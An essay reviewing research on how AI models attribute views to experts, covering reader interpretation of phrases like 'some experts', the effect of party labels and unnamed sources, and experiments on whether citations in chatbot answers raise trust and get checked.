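For many disputes there is no survey, and an expert's claim that most colleagues share their view is weak evidence, even if the expert is honest. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* reports a survey of people who had written reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Those who expected unusually high or low warming tended to think, wrongly, that their views were close to average.

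Counting search results is worse, because several pages may repeat one person's opinion.

The official position of a professional body is a better substitute. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that such positions deserve more weight than one expert's opinion, because a group can correct its members' biases. An assistant should attribute the position to the body, not to all its members, since a committee may have written it without asking them. If there is no official position, the assistant can cite a review article that describes how opinion is divided.

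Failing that, the assistant can name people and admit that it doesn't know how many agree with them:

> I found no survey of economists on this question. Two economists who have studied it reach different conclusions, and I can't tell which view is more common.

This is less satisfying than a percentage, but it stops the reader from treating two names as evidence of an even split.

Counts of experts are much less useful when people disagree about values, because economists have no special authority on them. Some users will want to know which view is more popular, and a public poll can show that, but popularity doesn't make a view right. On these questions, the assistant should choose whom to name mostly by the reasons they offer, and include people who start from different principles even if one side has more supporters.

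Many questions mix facts and values, and a survey can hide this. One economist who disagreed with Koehler's statement about taxi fares commented, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose." The economist objected to equating efficiency with welfare, which is largely a dispute about values. An assistant that saw only the word "disagree" could easily have named this person as an opponent of a policy they probably supported.

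## What readers infer from "experts say" and from a name

If an answer doesn't say how many experts agree, readers form their own impression, often from the wording alone. "Some economists", "many economists" and plain "economists" suggest different numbers, although each phrase can be true of almost any number. Naming the source can help readers decide how far to trust a view, but if the source is a political party, they may judge the party instead of the policy.

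### How many scientists are "scientists"?

Logically, "some experts agree" is true whether two experts agree or all of them do. But people usually conclude that some don't, because they assume a speaker who knew that every expert agreed would have said so. Linguists call this a scalar inference. "Many" is no more exact, since it has no agreed minimum.

Haigh, Birch and Pollet (2020), in *Does ‘Scientists believe…’ imply ‘All scientists believe...’?*, showed 351 English-speaking adults unfinished sentences such as "Scientists say..." For each one, participants moved a slider between "no scientists" and "all scientists" to show how many of the relevant scientists they thought it applied to.

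| Wording | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Few scientists, experts or researchers | 17.7% |
| Some scientists, experts or researchers | 32.1% |
| Scientists, experts or researchers, with no quantity | 53.8% |
| Many scientists, experts or researchers | 59.3% |

These averages show how a true sentence can mislead. Take the invented survey in which 95 of 100 climate economists preferred a carbon tax and five disagreed. "Some economists disagree" is true, but a reader who took "some" at its average value would think that about a third of economists disagreed, more than six times the real share. (The fragments had no subject matter. Readers who already know something about the dispute will adjust their estimates.)

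The averages also hide how differently people read the same words. For the phrases without a quantity, one person's estimates averaged 2% and another's averaged 100%. The choice of words mattered much less. The average stayed between 50% and 57% whether the fragment referred to scientists, experts or researchers, and whether they "say", "think" or "believe". An assistant therefore gains almost nothing by changing "experts say" to "researchers believe".

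Haigh and colleagues had expected people to start with a high estimate and lower it on reflection. To test this, they made 182 other people answer within about three seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, then let them reconsider for as long as they liked. The average estimate rose only slightly, from 60.7% to 61.8%. Reading more carefully probably won't resolve the ambiguity, because the sentence leaves out the number.

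Adding "some" at least stops most people from imagining that everyone agrees. Haigh, Birch and Clelland (2024), in *“Experts think…” The production and comprehension of propositional attitude generics*, asked 968 people to choose the best paraphrase of phrases like "Experts think" or "Some experts think". Of those who saw "some", 94% chose "some but not all experts", compared with 61% of those who saw the phrase without it. The rest of that second group chose a paraphrase that allowed for complete agreement. People also gave the lowest and highest percentage of experts the phrase could refer to. The median range was 2% to 50% for "some experts" and 10% to 90% for "experts".

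A range of 10% to 90% is nearly useless to a reader, but people who know the true percentage use the phrase less loosely. In a second experiment, participants read about a dead whale on a British beach and learned what percentage of experts thought a ship had hit it. They then chose between a headline beginning "Experts believe" and one beginning "Some experts believe". Most chose "Some experts believe" when agreement was below 70%. In a repeat that tested fewer percentages, with more people at each, 69% chose "Experts believe" when agreement was 80%.

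A reader who sees "experts believe" can reasonably suspect that a large majority of experts do. That inference depends on the writer knowing the percentage and wanting to convey it. Headline writers may leave the percentage out because the shorter phrase sounds more conclusive. An assistant answering from memory may have no percentage to report, and Wikipedia's editors have found chatbots writing "scholars" when the source was one scholar.

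### Why a bare plural spreads so easily

A sentence that begins "Experts believe" is a generic, meaning it describes a whole category without indicating how many members it covers. Most people accept the generic "Ducks lay eggs" even though male ducks don't lay any. A generic is therefore hard to refute with a counterexample.

In 2010 Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman tested generics about imaginary animals, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. Some participants read "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches had them. Others learned the percentage first (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%) and judged whether the same sentence was true. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first group's estimates averaged about 95%, while the percentages at which the second group judged the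 sentence true averaged about 70%.

The 70% is based on a score for each person, which was the average of the percentages at which they accepted the sentence. Someone who accepted it at 50%, 70% and 90% but rejected it at 10% and 30% would score 70%. So the typical participant wanted the feature to be fairly common. Some people accepted generics at 10%, but it would be an exaggeration to say that people generally do. There was still a gap between the two tasks, which disappeared when the researchers used "most" instead of a generic.

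This gap allows a claim to become stronger as people repeat it, even if nobody lies. A writer learns that half of a group holds a view, accepts "the group believes it" as true, and writes that. A reader who sees only that sentence may conclude that nearly everyone in the group holds the view.

Cella and colleagues repeated the experiment with 112 American adults and found the gap again. They then compared imaginary animals with imaginary groups of people on a remote island, using another 213 adults. The gap was about the same for both, although people expect human groups to be more varied than animal species.

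Even so, "scientists believe" doesn't seem to suggest anything like 95%, since the averages in the slider experiments were between 54% and 62%. Readers know nothing about lorches, but they may know that scientists disagree, and some may have noticed that "scientists say" in a news story often means the team behind one study. The experiments also differed in method, so what people know about science may not explain the whole difference. For an assistant, the spread among readers is probably a bigger problem than the average, because the same sentence will leave one user thinking that a few economists hold a view and another thinking that all of them do.

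The reported claim can be generic too. "Minimum wages reduce employment" doesn't specify which minimum wage, where or when, as "California's 2024 increase reduced fast-food employment" does. Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues examined the titles, abstracts and other short summaries of 1,149 psychology articles and found that 89% described results with generics, according to the paper's own summary, reprinted in *Recently in the sister blog* (2020). DeJesus (2020), in *How scientists communicate*, gives the figure as 79%. Studies with more participants were no more likely to use generics than smaller ones, so readers can't take a generic claim as a sign of a large study.

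DeJesus and colleagues then showed research summaries to 1,578 people. One version might begin "People with dysphoria are less sensitive to positive information", and another might add "some people" and "under certain circumstances". Participants judged findings more important when they were worded more broadly. The paper's abstract attributes this view to "readers", which a commenter on the blog post found ironic because the participants were online workers and undergraduates.

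It is unclear how much an assistant can correct this with small changes of wording. In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, Clelland and Haigh (2025) found that people rated headlines without a quantity as slightly more important and more widely applicable than headlines with "some", such as "Exercise helps some teens". Putting the headline in the past tense made no difference. But *Generics in science communication*, which tested scientists as well as laypeople, found that participants judged past-tense conclusions to be less widely applicable and more credible than sweeping ones. So a narrower sentence may not sound weaker.

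The verb seems to matter more when it implies that a claim is true. Bownds (2024) reproduces a summary of eight studies, with 2,785 participants, that compared headlines about what people "know" with headlines about what they "believe", such as "Tortoise breeders believe tortoises are becoming more popular pets". Participants consistently treated the claim as more a matter of opinion when the headline used "believe". This supports Wikipedia's advice to prefer neutral verbs such as "said".

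### Unnamed sources in the news

Several experiments have tested whether people trust a news story less when it doesn't name its sources. In *Impact Of Unnamed Sources On Credibility Not Certain*, Smith (2007) gave people versions of stories with and without named sources. Readers rated a whistle-blowing story about equally credible either way, but they rated a story containing personal allegations less credible when it didn't name the accusers.

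Miglena Sternadori and Esther Thorson disagreed two years later in *Anonymous Sources Harm Credibility of All Stories*. Pjesivac and Rui (2014) also found harm in an experiment with 620 people in the United States and China. Participants in both countries rated stories with only anonymous sources as less credible than stories with identified ones. Pjesivac and Rui chose these countries because they assumed journalistic standards differed between them, so the shared result suggests the effect doesn't depend on American ideas of good reporting.

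Readers may consider why a name is missing, which would reconcile these results. A whistle-blower has an obvious reason to stay anonymous, while someone who attacks another person's character may just want to avoid answering for it. Smith's results fit this explanation, but Sternadori and Thorson's title allows no exceptions. An economist who has published a view on the minimum wage has no obvious reason to stay anonymous, so a reader who thought about it would see no good reason to write "some economists" instead of a name.

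These experiments measured the credibility of the story, which is different from the credibility of the source or the news outlet and from whether readers believed the claim. Readers can find a story well reported and still think the official it quotes is lying.

Higher credibility isn't always an improvement. If a named source is wrong, a reader who trusts the story more because of the name is worse off. If the sources are unnamed and nobody can check them, a careful reader should trust the story somewhat less. To show that names help people judge, an experiment would have to include good and bad sources and test whether readers told them apart more often when they had the names. A rise in average credibility wouldn't show this, because names could raise trust in good and bad sources equally.

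Readers may also notice a missing name less in an assistant's answer than in these stories, because "some experts argue" looks like background.

### When the name belongs to a party

The best-known evidence that names can distract people is Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003). Cohen gave American students with strong political views a fake newspaper report about a welfare plan. The generous version of the plan paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, with full medical insurance, food stamps and job training. The stringent version paid $250 a month, with partial medical insurance, and stopped after 18 months. Both were more extreme than any real American programme of the time.

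In two of the experiments, some students learned which party supported the plan and others didn't. Cohen paired each party with the plan its voters would normally dislike. The table gives average support on a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Students | Plan | No party named | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Generous | 4.75 | 3.20 (Republicans support it) |
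| Liberal | Stringent | 3.31 | 5.00 (Democrats support it) |
| Conservative | Generous | 3.00 | 5.00 (Republicans support it) |
| Conservative | Stringent | 4.71 | 3.57 (Democrats support it) |

When no party was named, liberals preferred the generous welfare plan and conservatives the stringent one. When the parties were named, both groups reversed their preferences. The names influenced liberals who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare as much as they influenced the others.

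Cohen checked whether the students had stopped reading once they saw a party's name. The conservatives who knew the parties' positions remembered about ten details of the plans, the same as those who didn't, and reported reading just as closely. They seem to have read the plan and then judged it as their party did. In the first experiment, the students said the details of the proposal contributed much more to their opinion (5.7 on a seven-point scale) than what the typical Democrat or Republican believes (3.3). A user influenced by a party's name in an assistant's answer probably wouldn't notice, so asking users whether names bias them would be a poor test.

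The newspaper report gave the parties' positions but also quoted politicians, one of whom accused Republicans of "victim blaming", so some students may have been responding to an argument. Cohen ran a smaller version with 29 liberals that left out the quotations and gave only the percentage of each party in favour. Their support for the generous plan was 5.20 when no party was mentioned and 4.07 when Democrats opposed it. A party's position could therefore lower support even without the quotations, though by less than in the main experiment.

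### How far Cohen's result extends

The experiments described above were small, with 29 to 79 students each, and Cohen had picked people who felt strongly about welfare. The plans were fictional, so nobody had an existing opinion of them. Cohen expected party labels to matter less on issues such as abortion, where people already know what they think.

Later research confirms that party labels influence people, but seldom so completely. In 2009 Adam Berinsky asked 4,019 American adults about military intervention in South Korea. Support was 12% to 22% higher when both parties backed the intervention than when both opposed it. Changing the stated reasons and the likely casualties had a smaller effect, moving support by 5% to 12%.

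Individual politicians can have a similar effect. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* describes a 2019 study by Barber and Pope, in which people moved towards a president's stated position whether it was liberal or conservative. The effect was stronger for Donald Trump, but Democrats also followed Barack Obama. Four experiments in *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues* suggest that neither side is much more susceptible to party cues.

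The size of the effect depends heavily on the issue. Coppock (2025), discussing another team's results, found the usual pattern on some issues: each party's support attracted its own voters and repelled the other's. On three other issues the effects were closer to zero. The effect may also be brief. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* points out that a large effect is weak evidence that parties shape what citizens think if most of it disappears ten minutes after the survey ends.

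Tappin and Mckay (2026) ran two large experiments, reported in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, to test whether people rely less on a party's position when they know more about the policy or when they think harder. Knowing more about the policy weakened the party's influence, but thinking harder didn't. An assistant that tells the user to "consider this carefully" would therefore probably achieve little, while one that explains what a bill does might help. NOMIS Foundation's summary of the research, *Policy over party*, adds that the strength of this effect varied by issue. Some people may also use the details of a policy to work out which side their own group would take.

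Following a party isn't necessarily a mistake. Coppock suggests that people may use a party's position to infer what a policy contains, which is sensible when the description is short. A voter who has usually agreed with one party, and learns that it opposes a minimum wage bill, has some reason to suspect that the bill contains something they would dislike. Cohen's students had less need to guess because their report gave amounts and time limits, but it still left out a lot, such as how the state would pay for the plan. Neither experiment can fully separate loyalty from inference, since both explanations predict that people will move towards their own party.

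### Describing the expert without a name

If names of parties and politicians can distract people, an assistant might describe a source's expertise instead. The description "an economist who compares neighbouring counties" identifies the kind of evidence the person uses without hinting at how the person votes. In Cohen's experiments, students who saw no party's name judged the plans by their contents. But those students saw no source at all, so the result doesn't show that a description of expertise would work as well.

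Readers may infer experts' politics even when the experts are described rather than named. In Votruba and Kwan's study, people who knew nothing about a group of experts guessed the group's politics from how strongly it supported the Affordable Care Act. A user who reads that "labour economists" support a higher minimum wage could likewise assume that they are Democrats. Naming the economists might then reduce the bias, if the reader looked one up and found a record that didn't fit the guess.

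The description may also signal the source's politics. Most people who haven't heard of the Cato Institute would learn more about its politics from "a libertarian think tank" than from its name. To remove that signal, an assistant would have to write "a think tank", which is about as informative as "a source".

What the reader loses depends on who the source is. For an academic economist, a good description preserves the field and the method, but not the track record or the chance to look up the work. For an interest group, the missing name may be the most important fact. In the case of the Employment Policies Institute's survey, the assistant could write:

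> A group that opposes higher minimum wages commissioned a survey of 166 economists, and reports that most of them expect job losses.

(The second half of the sentence is invented.) This discloses the relevant interest, but the user still can't find the survey. Adding the institute's name would fix that with little downside, because the disclosed interest already gives a reason to dismiss the survey to anyone inclined to do so politically.

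Most users probably don't associate most economists' names with a political side. A reader who has never heard of David Neumark or Arindrajit Dube can't judge the minimum wage by whether they like those economists. The results on party labels are a reason to be careful about naming politicians, parties and famous campaigners, but not a good reason to leave out researchers' names. Because researchers are unfamiliar, though, their names are of limited use to a reader who doesn't look them up.

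When a party's position is part of the question, the assistant has to name the party. If someone asks who supports a bill, "some lawmakers" doesn't answer the question. If the user asks whether the bill would work, the assistant can explain what it does and what the evidence shows, and mention the parties only if that helps. Tappin and McKay's results support including the details, but they don't establish that putting them before the party's name makes a difference.

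Cohen also found, unexpectedly, that students rated a plan more highly if it went against its supporters' usual politics. With Republican supporters, the generous plan scored 4.94 and the stringent one 3.70. An assistant could name a conservative who supports a higher minimum wage, and the surprise might make a partisan reader pay attention. If that person is unusual on their own side, the assistant should say so, or the reader may think the two parties agree more than they do.

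### From headlines to assistants

These experiments used isolated phrases, headlines, news reports and survey questions. None varied how an AI assistant attributed a view, so applying their results to assistants is an inference. That inference is probably safe for the meaning of "some" and "many", because people understand these words the same way when they use a chatbot. Users will also still have to guess how many experts "experts believe" refers to.

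Findings about credibility are less safe to extend from newspapers to assistants. Newspaper readers may hold an unnamed source against the reporter, who could have insisted on a name. Users may not think of an assistant as having sources, and may take "experts say" as its summary of everything it has read. If so, vague attribution would reduce trust in an assistant less than in a newspaper. Users can also ask "Which experts?", which readers of a printed story can't. The effect of such follow-up questions would have to be tested separately, because a user who trusts the first answer may never ask.

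*Generics in science communication* found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret sweeping scientific conclusions differently. A scientist may write "statins reduce heart attacks" with certain patients in mind, and a patient may read it as a promise. A model that repeats the sentence in a summary may not detect the difference, because its own reading matches neither. It would do better to copy the group, place and date from the study than to guess how broadly the user will take "statins" or "economists".

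A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could write several versions of an answer about the minimum wage, attributing the same views to "some economists", to economists described by their methods, to named economists, and to a stated percentage of economists in a poll. They could then ask users how many economists hold each view and compare the estimates with the poll. They could also make one of the sources unreliable and see which users noticed, to find out whether names improve judgement.

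## Whether citations make readers trust and check AI answers

The usual argument for giving sources is that readers can check them. A reader who doubts that David Neumark thinks minimum wages reduce employment, for example, can follow a link to his paper. But a link could also make an answer look reliable to people who never open it, which would add as much credibility to wrong answers as to right ones. Researchers have tested this by varying the links that come with an answer. They didn't vary whether the answer named anyone, so their results are only indirect evidence about attribution.

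### Links to irrelevant pages

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. ChatGPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Participants saw no citations, one or five. For just under half of those who saw citations, the links came from other people's questions, so they were usually irrelevant to the answer. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

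Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and the increase was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random. That may be too strong, because the gain with random citations is only about 0.13 points, and each of the two estimates being compared has a standard error of about 0.09. The analysis also treats about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are. A safer conclusion is that irrelevant links did not noticeably reduce trust in an answer.

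Participants could check a citation by hovering over its number to see the web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. People who checked tended to trust the answer less. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 0.06 fewer checks.

The study doesn't show that checking lowers trust. The researchers decided at random who saw citations, but participants chose whether to check them, and people who already doubted an answer had more reason to. Ding and colleagues expected doubters to check more, since they start from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. To find out how checking affects trust, they would have had to tell a random half of the participants to check. There is some evidence that checking had little effect, because people who checked a random citation didn't trust the chatbot's next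 few answers any less.

Participants also rated answers to political questions about 0.3 points higher than other answers and didn't check them significantly more often. The researchers suspect that people phrased political questions in ways that invited agreeable answers.

### A larger experiment

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans Google's AI answers to nine questions, including five policy disputes such as whether gun control reduces crime. Adding links raised trust by only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. When they replaced a good link with a broken or irrelevant one, trust fell by 0.02 points, which could be due to chance.

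Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are invented or broken. But they put only one bad link in an answer, so someone who opened a different link would have found nothing wrong. The experiment can't show how people would react if every link were bad.

Links significantly raised trust in the answer about civilian oversight of the police, but not in those about gun control, immigration, taxes or healthcare. People may have had firmer opinions on the other four topics, which a link would do little to change.

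Links also raised trust in a wrong answer from Google. The question was how governments fight inflation, and the answer included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation. One of its sources was an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation".

### Trust and accurate trust

Higher trust is an improvement only if the answer deserves it. Trust is accurate when readers trust right answers more than wrong ones. This is possible even on a disputed question, because an assistant can be right or wrong about who holds a view. For example, a reader with accurate trust would be more confident in an answer that reported Neumark's and Dube's conclusions correctly than in one that swapped them.

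Kim, Vaughan and colleagues studied a closely related question in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They had 308 Americans answer difficult factual questions with help from an AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers in advance, and half of them were wrong. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference in percentage points |
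|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Three sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| An explanation and three sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Without an explanation or sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers sounded more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, though the increase may be due to chance. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant.

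Sources without an explanation did most to protect people from wrong answers, but they aren't necessarily the best choice for an accurate assistant. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people still behaved as they do in the table, they would end up with the right answer about 74% of the time with an explanation and sources, and 69% of the time with sources alone. Sources alone would be better only if Theta were right less than about 57% of the time.

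Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who were shown sources but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to open sources, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. They still got the question wrong almost two-thirds of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The sources in actual AI answers are often worse, as earlier sections described.

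Some participants treated missing sources as a warning, and 29 said they had rejected answers for that reason. Rejecting unsourced answers works only if assistants cite sources more often when they are right. In the news test by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-5 cited sources in 98% of its answers and got 85% right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 85% and got 94% right. Citation rate and accuracy were not significantly related across all six chatbots, though six is too few to rule out a relationship.

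People can also catch a mistake without opening a source if the answer contradicts itself. Theta wrongly said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. Participants agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers that had consistent explanations, but with only 69.7% of those that had contradictory ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves. Still, the result is a reason for assistants to include figures. If an assistant wrote that "most economists agreed" but also gave the Clark Center's figure of 45%, an attentive reader would notice the mistake from the answer alone.

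In a more recent experiment, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 Americans saw an AI answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with or without signs of the AI's sources or confidence. These signs changed people's first impressions of the chatbot only slightly, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. On a disputed question, readers are unlikely to be told whether the answer is correct, so their first impressions may last longer.

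### How many of 10,000 readers would open a source?

In a survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% said they checked AI answers some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did. Records of what people do online are less encouraging.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Google put an AI summary above the results of 12,593 of their searches. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. The kinds of question that produce summaries might also affect how often people click. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same data and found that the difference remained after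 accounting for the wording of the search and each person's habits.

People rarely clicked on references even before AI summaries. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, 2020) reports that readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page views. They did so more often on short or low-quality articles, which suggests that many were looking for information the article lacked rather than checking what it said.

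The evidence for chatbots is thin. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT had the highest click rate, about 12%.

The table shows what these rates would mean if 10,000 people each read one page or answer.

| Setting | Share who opened a source | Out of 10,000 readers |
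|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia on a phone | 0.13% | 13 |
| Wikipedia on a computer | 0.56% | 56 |
| Google's AI summaries | 1% | 100 |
| ChatGPT, with students asked to judge accuracy | About 12% | About 1,200 |
| Theta's answers with sources | 26% | 2,600 |

Fewer than 100 of the 10,000 readers would check a particular attribution. If a summary cites three sources and people open each equally often, about 33 would open the one that shows what Neumark concluded.

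However, Pew may have missed some clicks. It counted only the first three sources in each summary, and it collected the summaries in April, by which time Google may have changed the links.

Click rates on search pages may also be a poor predictor of click rates in chat. Many people who search Google want a quick fact or a particular website, and they get an AI summary without asking for one. On a phone, they may have to tap "Show more" before they see any sources. Someone who asks a chatbot about the minimum wage has chosen to ask an AI, may care more about the answer, and can ask a follow-up question instead of clicking. These differences could make the rate in chat higher or lower than 1%. The laboratory rates are probably too high, because participants were given a task in which accuracy mattered. Nobody seems to have published a click rate for ordinary chatbot conversations about disputed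 questions.

Click counts also leave out the most common kind of checking. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, people were more likely to look for other information online than to review the sources the AI provided. A name gives these people something to search for, even without a link.

### Can a few careful readers protect the rest?

Perhaps most readers don't need to check, as long as somebody does. This works fairly well on Wikipedia, where all readers of an article see much the same page. According to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), Wikipedia's references received more than 14 million clicks in one month of 2019, despite the tiny click rate. If each view has a 0.29% chance of leading to a click, the chance that at least one of 1,000 views does so is

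1 − 0.9971¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 94.5%.

A reader who finds that a reference doesn't support the article can correct it or add a warning, which helps everyone who comes later.

A chatbot's answer usually has one reader. If that reader opens sources as rarely as people do from Google's summaries, there is a 1% chance that they open one. If they do and find a mistake, they have no shared page to correct, and the next person to ask may get different wording, with or without the same error. Li and Aral describe every AI response as "unique", and *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) is largely about how AI search results vary when someone repeats a query. Google's summaries are a little more like Wikipedia, because many people may run the same search, but Pew notes that they can also change over time.

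Readers who check AI answers also differ from those who don't. If people mostly check answers they already doubt, they will probably miss errors that suit their politics.

Checkers can still help others when an assistant keeps making the same kind of mistake and somebody collects examples. The European Broadcasting Union's journalists did this, and a developer could do it with users' complaints. Collecting examples can help developers improve the assistant, but it doesn't tell a user when the answer in front of them credits the wrong person. It also works only if the assistant names the people whose views it reports. The journalists could show that ChatGPT had credited Zelensky with a minister's words, but they couldn't have tested a claim about what "officials" had said.

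### Putting the source beside the claim

An assistant can show excerpts from its sources to people who won't open them. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29, who tended to prefer excerpts connected to particular claims over plain links. One liked being shown "exactly which part was taken from the source". Another said they skipped sources when in a rush.

He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, tested four layouts with 372 people. Each participant used a chatbot to research and write a short essay on a disputed question, such as whether the US government should provide universal healthcare. The chatbot's sources appeared on cards with a title, a website name and a snippet of text. The table gives averages for the whole session, which usually lasted four or five rounds of conversation.

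| Where the cards appeared | Times people moved the mouse over a card | Times people opened a source |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a "Used Sources" button | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Over the text, when the mouse was on a citation | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Below the answer | 26.0 | 2.2 |
| Beside the claim | 33.1 | 2.6 |

People looked at the cards most when the cards were beside the claim, although some of the mouse movements counted as looks may have been accidental, since the cards were always on the screen. People opened sources most often when the cards were hidden, probably because a visible snippet satisfies some who would otherwise have opened the page. That saves time if the snippet contains the evidence, but it harms readers who needed the rest of the page.

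The layout made no significant difference to how much people trusted the chatbot, but it may have affected their essays, which a language model scored. When the source cards were beside the claim, essays scored better as the chatbot gave more citations. This didn't happen when the cards were hidden, but when there were few citations, essays scored worse with the cards beside the claim than with them hidden. He and Liu required everyone to watch a video about the cards and cite at least four sources, so ordinary users would probably pay the cards much less attention.

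Colour-coded warnings are another option, but they may discourage careful reading. Li and Aral showed some participants answers with orange highlighting on claims that had conflicting evidence online, and some of these answers also had green highlighting on well-supported claims. The highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, and people spent about five seconds less on each answer. They may have treated the colours as a verdict and seen no need to look further.

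When an AI assistant attributes a view to a named person, the best thing to show beside the claim is probably the passage where that person expresses the view. The passage has to be long enough to show who is speaking. For example, Harsanyi's article quotes a line from Krugman and disputes it. If a snippet contained only that line, readers might attribute the view to Harsanyi.
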